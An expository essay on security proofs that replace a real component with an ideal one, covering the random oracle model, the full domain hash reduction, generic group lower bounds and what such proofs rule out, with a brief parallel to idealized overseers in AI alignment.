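# What a proof with an idealized component rules out, in cryptography and in AI alignment

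## Security proofs that replace a real part with an ideal one

Some security proofs in cryptography replace a real part of a system, such as a hash function, with a mathematically perfect stand-in called an ideal component. Cryptographers often read such a proof as showing that any successful attack on the real system must exploit a property that the real part has and the ideal one lacks.

This interpretation is commonly taught. In *CS 594*, a graduate course in cryptography, Block (2026) teaches that these proofs indicate what security to expect against attacks that do not depend on specific properties of the real hash function. *The Random Oracle Model*, an online note, treats a very similar interpretation as the correct one. To judge this interpretation, we need to know exactly where a proof relies on the ideal component, which requires working through one proof in full.

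### Hash functions, signatures and reductions

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short output of fixed length. SHA-256 returns 256 bits whether the input is a word or a film. The usual requirement is collision resistance, which means that no efficient algorithm can find two different inputs with the same output, except with negligible probability. Practitioners expect much more than this, and *Random Oracles are Practical* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1993) gives the example of MD5, a hash function with 128-bit outputs that was then widely used. People expected it to be hard to find an input that hashes to itself, or one whose hash has more than 120 ones. No formal definition covered a large fraction of these expectations, and Bellare and Rogaway were not sure that anyone could find one.

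A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms. Key generation produces a public key and a matching secret key. Signing takes the secret key and a message and returns a signature. Verification takes the public key, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects. In the standard definition of security, a forger is an algorithm that holds the public key and can request signatures on messages of its choice, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures. It succeeds if it outputs a valid signature on any message whose signature it did not request, even a meaningless one.

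Many signature schemes rely on a trapdoor permutation, a function f that rearranges a finite set so that every element has exactly one preimage. Anyone can compute f(x), but finding f⁻¹(y) for a random y is infeasible without a secret, the trapdoor. The best-known candidate is RSA. Its public key consists of an exponent e and a number N that is the product of two large secret primes. The function is f(x) = xᵉ mod N, and the trapdoor is a second exponent d for which f⁻¹(y) = yᵈ mod N.

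The simplest way to sign with such a function is to apply f⁻¹ to the message itself. Dodis, Oliveira and Pietrzak trace this idea to Diffie and Hellman in *On the Generic Insecurity of the Full Domain Hash* and explain why it fails. An attacker can pick any value σ and compute m = f(σ), which makes σ a valid signature on m without using any secret. Hashing the message first prevents this attack, because the attacker would then need a message whose hash equals f(σ). The hash function must be collision resistant, since two messages with the same hash share a signature, but cryptographers already knew in 1993 that collision resistance is not sufficient.

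Cryptographers prove that if no efficient algorithm can invert f at a random point, then no efficient forger exists. They prove this with a reduction, which is an algorithm that runs a hypothetical forger as a subroutine, supplies everything the forger expects from the outside world, and converts the resulting forgery into a solution to another problem, in this case inverting f at a random point. The result is conditional because nobody can prove outright that forging signatures is infeasible, and nobody has even proved that RSA is hard to invert.

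### The random oracle and the two-step method

A random oracle is an ideal hash function, drawn uniformly at random from all functions with the given inputs and outputs. Every party, including attackers, can only query it. The first query on an input returns a fresh random value, and every later query on that input, from any party, returns the same value. Being able to query a component without seeing how it works inside is called oracle access.

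No computer program can be a random oracle. Writing down a random function from 256-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs would take a table of 2²⁶⁴ bits, while the code of a real hash function fits on a page or two. Bellare and Rogaway acknowledged this gap and proposed a two-step method for designing protocols despite it. First, the designer defines the security goal in a world where all parties share a random oracle, designs a protocol for that world, and proves that it meets the goal. In the second step, called instantiation, the designer replaces every oracle query with a computation of a real hash function h.

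The proof covers only the first step. Bellare and Rogaway described the second as "only a heuristic whose success we trust from experience". They did not claim to have invented the method. Fiat and Shamir had already used a public random oracle in 1986 to turn an identification scheme into a signature scheme, and much unproven use of hash functions followed a similar intuition.

An older tool, the pseudorandom function, doesn't remove the heuristic step for signature schemes. It has a proper definition and can stand in for a random function in a proof, but only while its seed stays secret from the attacker. Anyone who verifies a signature has to compute the hash, so the seed would have to be public and the attacker would have it too.

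The method requires the protocol, and the problem it solves, to be independent of the hash function that the designer will eventually use. To see why, suppose a signer publishes its secret key whenever the hash of zero equals the SHA-256 hash of zero. With a random oracle this happens with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the scheme is as secure as it would be without the rule, but with SHA-256 the signer always publishes its key.

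Bellare and Rogaway left independence informal. Their thesis was that a suitable hash function should work for any protocol that did not deliberately anticipate the mechanism replacing its oracle. They suggested mixing a random constant into the hash function when it replaces the oracle, so that no protocol designed earlier could refer to the resulting function. They also judged plain MD5 too structured for the role and preferred modified versions, such as one that keeps only the first 64 bits of the output. It is uncertain how much the independence condition excludes, because it concerns one chosen hash function at a time, and some schemes fail with every real hash function.

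### One proof in full: full domain hash

The full domain hash scheme signs a message m by computing σ = f⁻¹(H(m)), where f is a trapdoor permutation and H is a hash function that maps messages onto the whole domain of f. Anyone can verify the signature by checking that f(σ) = H(m). Bellare and Rogaway (1993) proved the scheme secure for any trapdoor permutation, with H modeled as a random oracle. *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1996) repeats the proof for RSA and calculates explicit security bounds.

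Suppose a forger succeeds with probability ε after at most n hash queries and s signature requests. The reduction uses this forger to build an inverter, which receives the public description of f and a random challenge point y and must find f⁻¹(y) without the trapdoor. To do this, the inverter must give the forger valid signatures, which it cannot compute directly, and arrange for the forgery to reveal f⁻¹(y).

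It can do both by controlling the hash values. We can assume that the forger always queries the hash of a message before requesting its signature or outputting a forgery on it, because the inverter can make any missing query on the forger's behalf. There are then at most q = n + s + 1 different hash queries, and the inverter proceeds as follows.

1. It picks a number j at random between 1 and q. This is its guess as to which hash query will concern the message that the forger eventually forges.
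2. When the i-th hash query arrives, for a message mᵢ with i different from j, the inverter picks a random element rᵢ of the domain, records it, and answers H(mᵢ) = f(rᵢ).
3. When the j-th query arrives, it answers H(mⱼ) = y. The challenge is now planted.
4. When the forger requests a signature on mᵢ, with i different from j, the inverter returns rᵢ. If the request is for mⱼ, the inverter gives up.
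5. When the forger outputs a message and a signature σ, the inverter outputs σ as its candidate for f⁻¹(y).

The signatures in step 4 are valid because H(mᵢ) = f(rᵢ), so rᵢ = f⁻¹(H(mᵢ)). The inverter chose each signature first and then set the hash to match. The reduction is using the same trick that an attacker used to break the scheme without a hash.

The hash answers also have the same distribution as those of a true random oracle. Because f is a permutation and rᵢ is uniformly random, f(rᵢ) is uniformly random, and so is y. Their distribution therefore doesn't depend on which query carries the challenge, so if the forger outputs a valid forgery on one of the messages mᵢ, the chance that i = j is 1/q. If i = j, the forger cannot have requested a signature on mⱼ, so the inverter did not give up. The forged signature σ then satisfies f(σ) = H(mⱼ) = y, which makes σ the preimage of y that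 the inverter had to find.

The inverter thus succeeds with probability at least ε/q. Put the other way round, if no algorithm with comparable running time inverts f with probability greater than ε′, then

ε ≤ (n + s + 1) · ε′.

The running time grows only by about one evaluation of f per query. The factor n + s + 1 is the loss of the reduction, which comes from having to guess j.

The security loss in such a proof can be large. Bellare and Rogaway considered a forger that computes 2⁶⁰ hashes and sees 2³⁰ signatures. Even if the chance of inverting RSA is as low as 2⁻⁶¹, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of forgery is at most about 1/2. With such numbers, the proof would not rule out even attacks that use no special property of the hash function, so readers have to check the bound as well as the theorem's wording to see whether it excludes them. A larger RSA modulus compensates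 for the loss. Bellare and Rogaway estimated that full domain hash needed a 3447-bit modulus to give the guarantee that a modified, randomized scheme gave with 1024 bits.

Later work showed that much of this loss came from the proof, not the scheme. *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (Coron, 2000) puts the challenge y in the answers to many hash queries instead of guessing a single query. For each message, the inverter answers rᵉ with probability p and y · rᵉ with probability 1 − p, using a new random r each time. It can sign messages of the first kind, and dividing a forgery on any message of the second kind by r gives f⁻¹(y). All s signature requests must be for messages of the first kind and the forgery must be on one of the second, which happens with probability at least pˢ(1 − p). The best choice of p reduces the loss to about 2.7 times s, regardless of the number of hash queries.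 In the example above, the bound on forgery drops from 1/2 to roughly one in 800 million.

For a decade, cryptographers believed that no reduction could do better than a loss proportional to s. Then Kakvi and Kiltz found a gap in the impossibility argument as applied to RSA. In *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited*, they gave a proof with almost no loss, under a stronger assumption than the hardness of inverting RSA. Their proof also treats the hash function as a random oracle.

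### Where the proof uses the ideal component

The reduction relies on the random oracle in two ways. First, the inverter receives every hash query. The forger has no other way to learn a hash value in the ideal world, so the inverter has a complete list of the messages the forger has hashed. A forger that attacks a scheme built on SHA-256 runs the hash function's code on its own machine, so, as Block notes, the reduction cannot observe how the forger uses it.

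Other proofs depend even more heavily on the list of queries. In one of the 1993 encryption schemes, the sender hides a message by combining it with the hash of a random value r, and also sends f(r). An attacker can learn something about the message only by querying the hash of r, so the reduction waits for that query and reads r from it, which inverts f.

The proof also relies on the random oracle when the inverter chooses the hash answers. The inverter can set H(mᵢ) to f(rᵢ) and H(mⱼ) to the challenge y because a random oracle's value at a new input is not fixed until someone queries it. SHA-256's values were all fixed when its designers published it, so the inverter cannot plant a challenge among them. Even with an ideal hash, planting the challenge requires outputs that cover the whole domain of f. The signature standard that Bellare and Rogaway criticized in 1996 padded a 128-bit hash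 with fixed bytes up to the length of N. At most 2¹²⁸ points have that form, so a random y is almost never among them, and the hardness of inverting RSA did not suffice to prove the standard secure even with an ideal hash.

This freedom to choose answers appears to be essential to the proof. Fischlin, Lehmann and colleagues (2010) distinguished reductions that may choose the oracle's answers freely, in a limited way, or not at all. They proved that no black-box reduction exists for full domain hash when this freedom is limited. A black-box reduction uses its ingredients only through their inputs and outputs.

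Dodis and colleagues asked which assumptions about f would allow a black-box proof for full domain hash with some real hash function in place of the oracle, even one tailored to f. Roughly, no assumption is enough if a truly random permutation would also satisfy it, so a proof would have to use further structure in f, such as the multiplicative structure of RSA. This rules out a routine repair of the 1993 proof that replaces the oracle with a good enough real hash function and keeps the assumption about f as general as before. The result is not an attack, and Dodis and colleagues did not know how to break full domain hash with RSA and SHA-1. They reported that most practitioners hoped the combination was secure.

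### The corresponding assumption in AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their designers or users intend. Proposals for solving it often include an overseer or a predictor. An overseer is a person, group or model whose judgements are used to train or check an AI system. A predictor is a system that forecasts observations, such as the next word of a text or the result of an action. Real overseers make mistakes and real predictors are approximate, but some alignment arguments assume an overseer who answers every question correctly, for example when judging a debate between AI systems, or a predictor that performs exact Bayesian inference with unlimited computation.

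## Generic attacks and what a proof says about them

A proof with an ideal component covers attacks that only query that component. Cryptographers call such attacks generic. In the exact definition, the attacker has oracle access to the component, and its probability of success is averaged over all possible components.

### What makes an attack generic

Suppose a scheme uses a hash function H, and an algorithm A attacks the scheme with only oracle access to H. A's success probability is the chance that it breaks the scheme when H is a uniformly random function, averaged over the scheme's keys and A's own random choices. A generic attack is an algorithm that succeeds by this measure. Since it needs only answers to its hash queries, it also runs against the real scheme, where the answers are computed with SHA-256.

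The average matters because restricting an algorithm to oracle access alone excludes very little. Suppose someone found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash and wrote an algorithm that prints them. The algorithm never examines the code of SHA-256 and makes no queries, yet it outputs a SHA-256 collision every time. Against a random function with 256-bit outputs, the same two inputs collide with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the algorithm's average success rate is almost zero and it is not a generic attack.

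A bound on an algorithm's average success also does not limit its success against one particular function, such as SHA-256.

### The collision bound

The simplest bound on generic attacks concerns collisions. Suppose H has n-bit outputs and A makes q different queries. Each new answer is uniformly random and independent of the earlier ones, however A chooses its inputs, so any given pair of answers agrees with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair agrees is at most the sum of the individual chances:

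Pr[collision] ≤ q(q − 1)/2 · 2⁻ⁿ < q²/2ⁿ⁺¹.

If A outputs inputs that it never queried, we can count them as two extra queries, which hardly changes the result.

For n = 256 and q = 2⁸⁰, the bound is 2¹⁶⁰/2²⁵⁷ = 2⁻⁹⁷, or about one in 1.6 × 10²⁹. For q = 2¹²⁸, it is 2²⁵⁶/2²⁵⁷ = 1/2, which no longer rules out much. The true probability of a collision at that point is about 39 percent, so the bound is nearly tight. An attacker can reach that probability by hashing 2¹²⁸ different inputs and sorting the results, and the same procedure works on SHA-256. *Recommendation for Key Management*, from the US standards institute NIST, rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of security against collisions, which matches the 2¹²⁸ hashes this generic attack requires.

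### The generic group model

Many cryptographic schemes depend on a group, with or without a hash function. A cyclic group consists of the powers of one element g, the generator. If the group has prime order p, its elements are g⁰, g¹, …, gᵖ⁻¹. Anyone can multiply two elements. The discrete logarithm problem is to find x given g and gˣ. If this is easy, many widely used methods for exchanging keys and signing messages fail.

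The generic group model treats the group as the ideal component. *Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems* (Shoup, 1997) labels each element with its own random bit string. The attacker starts with the labels of g and gˣ. It can send an oracle any two labels it holds and receive the label of the elements' product or quotient. From the labels, the attacker can learn only whether two elements are equal. Shoup proved that an attacker making q queries finds x with probability O(q²/p), averaged over the labels and x, where p is the largest prime factor of the group's order.

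In the proof, a simulator answers the attacker's queries without choosing x. The attacker begins with g and gˣ and can only multiply and divide, so every element it reaches is g raised to some power a + bx, where a and b are known numbers. The simulator can therefore treat x as an unknown X, keep a list of expressions a + bX, and give each new expression a fresh random label. These labels tell the attacker nothing about x, because the simulator draws x only after the attacker has finished.

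This simulation matches a real group unless two different expressions have the same value at x. The equation a + bx = a′ + b′x has at most one solution modulo p, so a given pair coincides with probability at most 1/p. After q queries there are at most q + 2 expressions, and so at most (q + 2)(q + 1)/2 pairs. The attacker's final guess at x adds at most 1/p. The total is of order q²/p, so the attacker needs about √p operations for a reasonable chance of success.

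Pollard's rho method meets this bound. It walks through the group, recording a and b for the current element, and uses that element's label to decide whether to multiply by g, multiply by gˣ, or square. If the labels behave randomly, the walk returns to an earlier element after roughly √p steps, for the same reason that hash collisions appear after about 2ⁿᐟ² queries. The walk then repeats itself, and the attacker can detect this with little memory by running a second walk at twice the speed.

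The repeated element has two descriptions, and equating them gives x. In a group of order 101, for instance, 17 + 5x = 3 + 9x gives 4x = 14 and so x = 54, modulo 101. Shoup notes that the method's speed depends on the unproven assumption that the labels behave like a random mapping. An older generic method by Pohlig and Hellman doesn't need this assumption and takes about as long, but it uses much more memory.

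### Integers modulo a prime and elliptic curves

Shoup's bound is the same for every group of a given order, but in practice the discrete logarithm problem is much harder in some groups than in others.

The nonzero integers modulo a prime form a group under multiplication. The best attacks on this group belong to a family called index calculus, which uses the fact that the elements are integers and so have prime factors. For example, suppose an attacker working modulo 83 wants to find the x for which 2ˣ = 31. Every nonzero element modulo 83 is a power of 2, and exponents count modulo 82.

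The attacker first computes powers of 2 and keeps those that factor into small primes, such as 2⁷ ≡ 45 = 3 · 3 · 5 and 2¹⁷ ≡ 15 = 3 · 5. If log 3 and log 5 are the unknown exponents that give 3 and 5 as powers of 2, then 2 log 3 + log 5 = 7 and log 3 + log 5 = 17. Subtracting gives log 3 = −10, which is 72 modulo 82. The attacker then multiplies 31 by powers of 2 until the result also factors into small primes, and finds 31 · 2⁴ ≡ 81 = 3⁴. So x + 4 = 4 log 3 = 4 · 72, and x = 284, which is 38 modulo 82.

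Index calculus is not generic, because a random label has no prime factors. For large primes it takes subexponential time, far less than √p. In *The Structured Generic-Group Model*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Henzinger and Wu measured how much structure such an attack must use. They let the attacker multiply certain elements without a query, as it can when the labels are small integers. If this structure involves a fraction δ of the elements, the chance of success after q queries is at most of order q²/p + δq. An attack can therefore beat the generic bound only if the structure it uses involves more than about one element in √p. They also showed that, among algorithms that are generic except that they can factor elements as integers, a basic form of index calculus uses nearly the fewest group operations possible. They did not model the more sophisticated number field sieve.

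The other widely used groups are elliptic curves. Their elements are points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a prime, together with one extra point, and a formula combines any two points into a third. Nobody has found an equivalent of small primes on a well-chosen curve. Faster attacks exist for some special curves, but Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues report that the best known algorithms for many standard curves are generic.

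Official key sizes reflect this difference. A security level of 128 bits means that the best known attack takes about as much work as trying 2¹²⁸ keys. NIST gives the following minimum sizes, in bits:

| Security level | Integers modulo a prime | Elliptic curve |
|---|---:|---:|
| 112 | 2048 | 224 |
| 128 | 3072 | 256 |
| 192 | 7680 | 384 |
| 256 | 15360 | 512 |

These figures come from the 2020 edition of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management*. A draft revision published for comment in December 2025 keeps them unchanged.

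The elliptic-curve sizes are twice the security level, apart from rounding, as a √p attack implies. Going from 128 to 256 bits of security doubles the curve size but multiplies the modulus size for integers modulo a prime by five. Generic attacks still matter for the integers, because NIST requires a 256-bit private key alongside the 3072-bit modulus to prevent a generic search from finding the key in fewer than 2¹²⁸ operations.

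### An assumption about the attacker

A random-oracle proof needs more from a hash function than outputs that look random, which real hash functions may well produce. People often summarize such a proof by saying that the scheme is secure if its hash function behaves randomly. No real hash function literally does, and we would learn nothing about the real scheme from a theorem that assumed it did.

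In *The Random Oracle Model*, the cryptographer Douglas Stinson instead treats the proof as making "an assumption about the attacking algorithm rather than an assumption about the hash function". He calls an attack hash-generic if it obtains the function's values only by querying them and relies on no assumptions about values it has not queried. The second condition excludes the algorithm that prints a stored SHA-256 collision. On Stinson's reading, the proof rules out hash-generic attacks whether or not the real hash function is random, but does not cover any other attacks.

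The two readings lead to different conclusions about a simple way of authenticating messages. Two people share a secret key k, and the sender tags each message m with H(k‖m), the hash of the key followed by the message. If H is a random oracle, nobody without k can produce the tag for a new message. But SHA-256 and its predecessors process their input in blocks. A smaller function f combines each block with the result so far, and the last result is the hash. Anyone who sees the tag for m can use f to combine it with one more block and get a valid tag for a longer message without knowing k.

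SHA-256's outputs look random, so a designer who relied on the loose version of the common reading would probably approve this scheme. On Stinson's reading, the proof never covered the forgery, because the attacker uses how the hash function computes its values. Coron, Dodis and colleagues (2005) still call the forgery generic in *A new Design Criteria for Hash-Functions*, because it works for every choice of f, even an ideal one. Whether an attack is generic therefore depends on which part of the system the proof idealizes. Coron and colleagues proposed that a hash function built from an ideal f should be able to replace a random oracle in any scheme, even when attackers can query f directly. One way to do this is to discard part of the output, as Bellare and Rogaway had suggested for MD5.

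The lower bound also depends on the type of access the attacker has. In Shoup's model, equal elements have equal labels, so the attacker can recognize a repeated element without querying the oracle. In an earlier model by Babai and Szemerédi, one element could have several labels, and the attacker had to query the oracle to test whether two elements were equal. Shoup points out that the lower bound in that model is of order p instead of √p, and that the Pohlig–Hellman method does not work there.

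Shoup's theorem assumes classical queries, so it does not apply to quantum attackers. A quantum attacker can query the group operation on many inputs in superposition, and Shor's algorithm uses such queries to find discrete logarithms quickly in any group, without using any special features of the labels. The claim that a faster attack on a well-chosen curve must exploit its coordinates therefore holds only for classical attackers. *A New Approach to Generic Lower Bounds* (2024) uses separate quantum versions of the model. NIST's draft labels the strengths in the table above "classical" because a quantum computer could break both types of group with relatively few resources.

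### Doubts about generic groups

Koblitz and Menezes (2007) raised several doubts about this type of proof in *Another look at generic groups*, including the danger of errors in the proofs themselves. This is now a small worry for the discrete logarithm bound. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) reports that Barthe, Cederquist and Tarento formalized the main results, along with several applications, in the proof assistant Rocq. *Elton* (2026) also derives a bound of order q²/p in a formal logic for probabilistic programs. These checks do not cover every scheme that has a generic-group proof.

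Koblitz and Menezes also described an "ontological difference" between generic groups and random oracles. One plausible basis for this distinction is where the real components come from. Engineers design hash functions to have no usable structure and can replace a function if someone finds any. An elliptic curve has whatever structure its equation gives it. For example, the inverse of the point (x, y) is (x, −y), so a point and its inverse share an x-coordinate. In a generic group, their labels would be unrelated.

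Such structure can matter even when it does not help compute discrete logarithms. About half of all possible x-values belong to no point on a given curve, so a list of x-coordinates is easy to distinguish from a list of random numbers. A scheme that needs its group elements to look like random strings could therefore be secure with random labels and insecure on a real curve.

The details of the model matter too. In *To Label, or Not To Label (in Generic Groups)*, Zhandry compares Shoup's model with Maurer's, in which elements have no explicit labels. Zhandry shows that many textbook constructions fit Shoup's model but not Maurer's, although cryptographers often treat the two as equivalent.

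The usual response to these doubts is to claim less for the proofs. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues note that some problems are hard in generic groups but easy in every real group. They conclude that a generic bound means "any fast algorithm must be non-generic" but leaves open whether a fast algorithm exists. Such a result is useful if the excluded class includes the best known attacks.

Researchers have also enlarged the class of attacks where it was too narrow. *The Semi-Generic Group Model* does this for pairing-based cryptography, which uses elliptic curves with an additional map into another group. Its model is closer to the real groups and covers the best known algorithms for problems in this area.

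This answer is convincing for well-chosen elliptic curves, where Koblitz and Menezes themselves report that the best algorithms are variants of Pollard's rho method. The answer fails for the integers modulo a prime, where index calculus is much faster than any generic attack.

### When the best known attack matches the bound

For a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the generic bound and the best known classical attack are both about 2¹²⁸ operations. But Shoup's theorem alone doesn't show that such curves are hard to attack. Its bound is the same for every group of prime order p, because these groups all have the same structure and differ only in how they represent their elements. In one of them, the integers modulo p under addition, the discrete logarithm problem is to find x given g and x times g, which takes a single division modulo p.

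Elliptic curves stand out for their record against attack. Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed them for cryptography in 1985, and no one has since published a classical attack on well-chosen curves that is substantially faster than Pollard's method. Without Shoup's bound, this lack of progress might only mean that nobody had yet found the best way to combine group operations. The bound rules that out, apart from constant factors, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the coordinates have structure that an attacker could use.

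Stinson argues that the complicated relation between a curve's coordinates and its group operation is further evidence that the problem is hard. This is weaker evidence, because the relation looks just as complicated for the special curves that have faster attacks.

None of this proves that the problem is hard on a real curve. According to Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, barriers in complexity theory make it infeasible to prove that discrete logarithms are hard in any specific group. NIST bases its security levels on "currently known methods" and warns that better algorithms could change those levels.

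The hash function SHA-1 has 160-bit outputs, so a generic collision attack takes about 2⁸⁰ operations. SHA-1 was published in 1995, and for about ten years nobody published a faster attack. NIST now rates it below 80 bits of security for digital signatures, because cryptanalysts learned to find collisions by exploiting its internal structure.

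## What it means for an attack to exploit a specific defect

The faster collision attacks on SHA-1 must use some property of SHA-1 that random functions almost never have. Cryptographers often extend this inference to whole schemes, concluding that an attack on a scheme with an idealized proof exploits a specific defect, meaning a property that the ideal component lacks.

### The argument and its premises

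For a scheme that uses SHA-256, the argument runs as follows.

1. With a random oracle in place of the hash function, no attack within certain limits on time and queries succeeds with average probability above ε.
2. A particular attack A stays within those limits and breaks the scheme with SHA-256 with probability δ, which is much larger than ε.
3. Therefore A does better against SHA-256 than against a typical random function, so it uses a property that SHA-256 has and random functions lack.

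The first premise usually depends on a further assumption, which for full domain hash is that nobody can invert the trapdoor permutation. Someone who factors the RSA modulus can forge signatures whatever the hash function is, so we learn nothing about SHA-256 from their success. The attack must also fall within the theorem's limits, because one too large for the bound to exclude would not contradict the theorem. Finally, the attacker must stay inside the model. Someone who works out the secret key from the signing device's power consumption has broken the system without exploiting any defect in the hash function.

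Once we have excluded these alternatives, the first half of the conclusion follows because δ is larger than the average ε. The second half is stronger than what we can prove. We can prove only that SHA-256 belongs to the exceptional set of A, the set of functions against which A succeeds with probability at least δ. That set might not correspond to anything a cryptographer would recognize as a defect.

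### The size of the exceptional set

For each function H, let p(H) be the probability that A succeeds when the scheme uses H. The average of p(H) over all functions is at most ε. Suppose that p(H) is at least δ for a fraction μ of the functions. These functions alone contribute at least μδ to the average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero. So μδ ≤ ε, which gives

μ ≤ ε/δ.

This is a case of Markov's inequality. If ε = 2⁻⁸⁰ and δ = 1/2, the exceptional set contains at most 2⁻⁷⁹ of all functions, or about one in 6 × 10²³.

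The algorithm that prints two stored inputs reaches this bound exactly, because its exceptional set consists of the functions for which those inputs collide. The defect is easy to name in this case because it is the collision.

The ratio ε/δ, here 2⁻⁷⁹, is a share of all functions, not the probability that SHA-256 has a weakness that A can use. It would be that probability if someone had fixed A and then drawn SHA-256 at random from all functions, but nobody did. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, considers two ways of treating SHA-1 as a random draw. NIST might have sampled the 160-bit constant from which the function starts, or it might have sampled the whole function from some larger family. Rogaway finds both unconvincing because NIST never indicated that it had done either, the constant does not look random, and it is unclear what the other members of the family would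 be.

### Every usable hash function is already exceptional

There are 2^(2²⁶⁴) functions from 256-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs, one for each possible table of 2²⁶⁴ bits. Programs of at most one megabyte (2²³ bits) can compute fewer than 2^(2²³ + 1) of them. That is a fraction of less than 2^(2²³ + 1 − 2²⁶⁴), which is far smaller than 2⁻⁷⁹.

Every usable hash function has a short program. Functions with short programs make up far less than 2⁻⁷⁹ of all functions, so we learn very little just from knowing that SHA-256 belongs to a set of that size. A might use only the existence of a short program, in which case it would also break the scheme with SHA-3 or any other replacement. A would still be using something the ideal component lacks, but nobody could repair the scheme by choosing a better hash function. *The Random Oracle Model* allows for this possibility, noting that an algorithm might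 break a protocol "even for all possible hash functions" by using how the function is computed. Cryptographers have built schemes that fail with any hash function that has a short program.

Belonging to a small exceptional set is not enough to show that a component has a defect in any useful sense, since SHA-256 also belongs to the set that contains only SHA-256. Calling a property a defect becomes informative when someone can describe the property without mentioning that the attack succeeds, and when some other usable component lacks it. Designers can then check for the property in advance and replace a component that has it.

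### Attacks chosen after the function

The average in the first premise also assumes that the attack is fixed before the random function is chosen. Real attackers can study the function before choosing an attack, since SHA-256 has been public for more than two decades. A bound on the average success of each fixed attack does not rule out that every function has some attack that breaks it. Similarly, every six-digit code has a correct guess, even though any fixed guess is correct for only one code in a million.

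Such an attack always exists for collisions. Rogaway points out that any function with n-bit outputs must map two different strings of at most n bits to the same output, because there are more such strings than outputs. A short program that prints such a pair therefore exists for every hash function without a key, but nobody knows how to write one for SHA-256. So when people call a hash function collision resistant, they mean that nobody knows an efficient way to find a collision. Rogaway doubts that mathematics can formalize a statement about what people know.

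Rogaway solves this by changing the theorems. In a hash-then-sign scheme, the signer hashes a long message and signs the hash with an inner scheme that accepts only short messages. Someone with a working forger for this scheme can run it and record every message whose signature it requests. If the forged message has the same hash as a recorded message, the two messages are a collision. Otherwise the forger has produced a signature on a new hash value, which is a forgery against the inner scheme.

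The usual theorem concludes that an efficient collision finder or inner forger exists, which is trivially true because an efficient collision finder always exists. Rogaway's theorem instead specifies a procedure that anyone who can break the scheme can follow to obtain either a collision or an inner forgery.

This makes the defect concrete, because anyone can check that two messages have the same hash. A random-oracle proof gives no such result. If someone forges full domain hash signatures with SHA-256, the reduction cannot convert the forger into anything, because it cannot choose SHA-256's values. We learn only that SHA-256 is in the forger's exceptional set and have to find the reason ourselves.

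### One bound for all small attackers

A theorem could avoid the problem of order if it covered every possible attacker at once. The Markov bound is far too weak to prove such a theorem by adding up the exceptional sets of all attacks. If each set contains up to 2⁻⁷⁹ of all functions, the total can reach about 1 once we include every attack program of up to 78 bits, which is less than ten bytes.

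In *Lower Bounds on the Efficiency of Generic Cryptographic Constructions*, Gennaro and Trevisan proved a much stronger bound for inverting a random permutation. Let π be a permutation of the N = 2ᵗ strings of t bits. The attacker is a circuit of size at most 2ᵗᐟ⁵ that can query π and has to find x from π(x). It succeeds if it does this for more than a fraction 2⁻ᵗᐟ⁵ of all x.

They argue that a successful circuit would make π compressible. We could write down a description of π that omits which input belongs to which output for at least N³ᐟ⁵/2 of the points, then recover the missing information by running the circuit. There are few short descriptions, so few permutations can have one. For sufficiently large t, any fixed circuit therefore succeeds against less than a 2^(−N³ᐟ⁵/2) fraction of all permutations. There are only about 2^(N¹ᐟ⁵(log N)²/5) circuits of this size. Multiplying the two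 numbers shows that all but a 2^(−N¹ᐟ²) fraction of permutations resist every such circuit.

For t = 256, there are fewer than 2^(2⁶⁵) circuits, and the exceptional set of each contains less than a 2^(−2¹⁵²) fraction of all permutations. Together, these sets contain less than a 2^(−2¹²⁸) fraction. Almost every permutation therefore resists all small attackers, even those designed specifically for it.

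This answers the problem of order for one-wayness, but the problem of short programs remains. Permutations of 256-bit strings with a program of at most a megabyte make up less than 2^(−2²⁶³) of the total, so all of them would fit inside the exceptional set many times over. Nobody can currently prove that at least one of them lies outside it. Gennaro and Trevisan recall that the existence of a one-way function would imply P ≠ NP, the unproven claim that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient algorithm. If the claim is false, almost all permutations still resist every small attacker, but every permutation that we can compute efficiently has an efficient inverter.

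### Advice computed in advance

Cryptographers also model late-choosing attackers more directly, by giving them advice. In *Random Oracles and Auxiliary Input* (Unruh, 2007), this advice is a string of limited length that may contain any information about the random oracle, which the attacker then queries as before. Earlier definitions fixed the advice before drawing the oracle, so it could not contain a collision, even though an attacker's advice can contain one once a designer has replaced the oracle with a fixed function.

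A random oracle with outputs shorter than its inputs is not collision resistant in this model, because the advice can be a collision. The oracle remains one-way, because a short advice string cannot hold enough information to help invert it at most points. Unruh proves such results by replacing the oracle with one that is fixed at a limited number of points, which may depend on the advice, and random everywhere else. Roughly, a scheme fails if a few entries in the oracle's table are enough to break it. Unruh also proved that RSA-OAEP, a widely used encryption scheme, remains secure when attackers have this kind of advice.

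Coretti, Dodis and Guo (2018), in *Non-Uniform Bounds in the Random-Permutation, Ideal-Cipher, and Generic-Group Models*, calculated how much an attacker can gain from advice in several models. The highest success probabilities for an attacker with S bits of advice and T queries are roughly as follows, where N is the number of elements.

| Problem | Without advice | With S bits of advice |
|---|---:|---:|
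| Inverting a random permutation | T/N | ST/N |
| Discrete logarithm in a generic group | T²/N | ST²/N + T²/N |

For a permutation of 128-bit strings, 2⁶⁴ queries without advice succeed with probability about 2⁻⁶⁴. With 2⁶⁴ bits of advice, the same number of queries can succeed with substantial probability. This attack goes back to Martin Hellman in 1980, and it works against random permutations. An analyst who compared it with the bound in the first column would wrongly conclude that the real permutation had a defect, when the attacker gained only from preparing in advance.

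The discrete logarithm bound changes in a similar way. In a group of order 2²⁵⁶, an attacker with about 2⁸⁵ bits of advice needs only about 2⁸⁵ operations instead of 2¹²⁸, not counting the work of computing the advice. If the attacker computes the advice with generic operations, Shoup's bound applies to the preparation and the attack combined, which still require about 2¹²⁸ operations. Preparation therefore helps most when an attacker can reuse the advice against many targets in the same group.

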